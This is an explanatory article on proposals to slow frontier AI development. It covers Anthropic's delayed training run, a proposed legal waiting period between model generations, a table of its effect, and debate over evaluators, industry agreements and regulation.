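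Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development and promised to let in evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said labs should police themselves without forming a cartel. President Trump dismissed the idea, saying "whoever wins AI, wins."

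On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It would not use a new frontier model for research on its successors, except for safety work, for the first 14 days after training.

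If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Yet Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news. Shares move for many reasons, but this is some evidence that a lab can slow down a little without investors punishing it. The company was still competing. One of its managers told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing," and it had released two new models on 9 November.

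### How a waiting period would work

Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The table shows the effect if labs could not begin any work on a new model's successor until the wait was over.

| Time needed to build a successor | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 270 days |
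| 30 days | 44 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 100 days |

The faster AI becomes at building AI, the more the wait slows it down. With a 90-day wait between generations, a lab could build at most four generations a year, however good its models were. A lab that shortened its own work from 10 days to 5 would save only 5 days out of 100, so it would have less reason to hurry. A batch auction similarly gives a trader less reason to try to save a few microseconds.

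If every American lab waited, their ranking would stay much the same, as it did among trading firms when exchanges made every firm's cable the same length. Chinese labs would not have to wait, so in the worst case American labs would lose 90 days with each generation, and a lead of 6 to 12 months would be gone after two to four generations. They would actually lose less than that, because researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Amodei also wants to limit China's access to advanced chips.

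### What a lab could check about its rivals

A trading firm can look up its rivals' radio licences and see their towers. A lab can see when a rival releases a model, but not what the rival trains or how it uses unreleased models. Any lab that misses a deadline can claim that it was showing restraint, and some critics accused Anthropic of doing this. Amodei says that no security incident caused the delay. Before the essay came out, the company had told investors that it postponed training to protect the model from theft, but outsiders still can't check what the schedule would otherwise have been.

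Evaluators working inside a lab could check whether it had observed a waiting period. They would need to see which models its researchers used and on which days. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Such inspections would go much further than any that states are likely to allow of their weapons, because labs can let in a third party without giving their rivals access.

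METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access can be useful but limited. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in May and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In its November assessment, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other labs how to go faster.

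The Armstrong model gives some support to both secrecy and openness. A lab that learns how close its rivals are may take more risks, so keeping capabilities secret can be safer. But labs also need to know that their rivals are keeping their promises. Evaluators could meet both needs by reporting whether a lab had waited and completed its safety checks, without describing its models. Everyone would then have to trust the evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks labs are already giving evaluators less than the promised full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

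### Who could change the rules

An exchange can end its own speed race by changing how it handles orders, but it may not want to because it makes money selling speed. AI labs don't compete in any single market that could do the same. Chip makers come closest because all the labs need their products, but they also profit from the race. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call to slow down.

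If the labs made an agreement among themselves that covered safety, both they and the public might gain. But competitors who agree to slow down may also be agreeing to sell less or charge more, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. A lab that refused to sign could also overtake the others, as an outsider could in the trading model.

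A law would bind all the labs, at least within one country. Under Amodei's proposal, labs would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, and regulators could block its training, release or internal use. He leaves the exact capability limits to a qualified agency and suggests no values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but objects to letting the head of the leading lab decide how to control the race. A leader may prefer rules that preserve the current order. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on AI that surpasses human control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

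The US government has already slowed some releases. Fortune (2026) reported that, before the July letter, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own because of officials' concerns. But a lab can keep using a model in its own research while its public release is delayed. If governments controlled only releases, the race could continue inside the labs, where outsiders would find it harder to see who was ahead.
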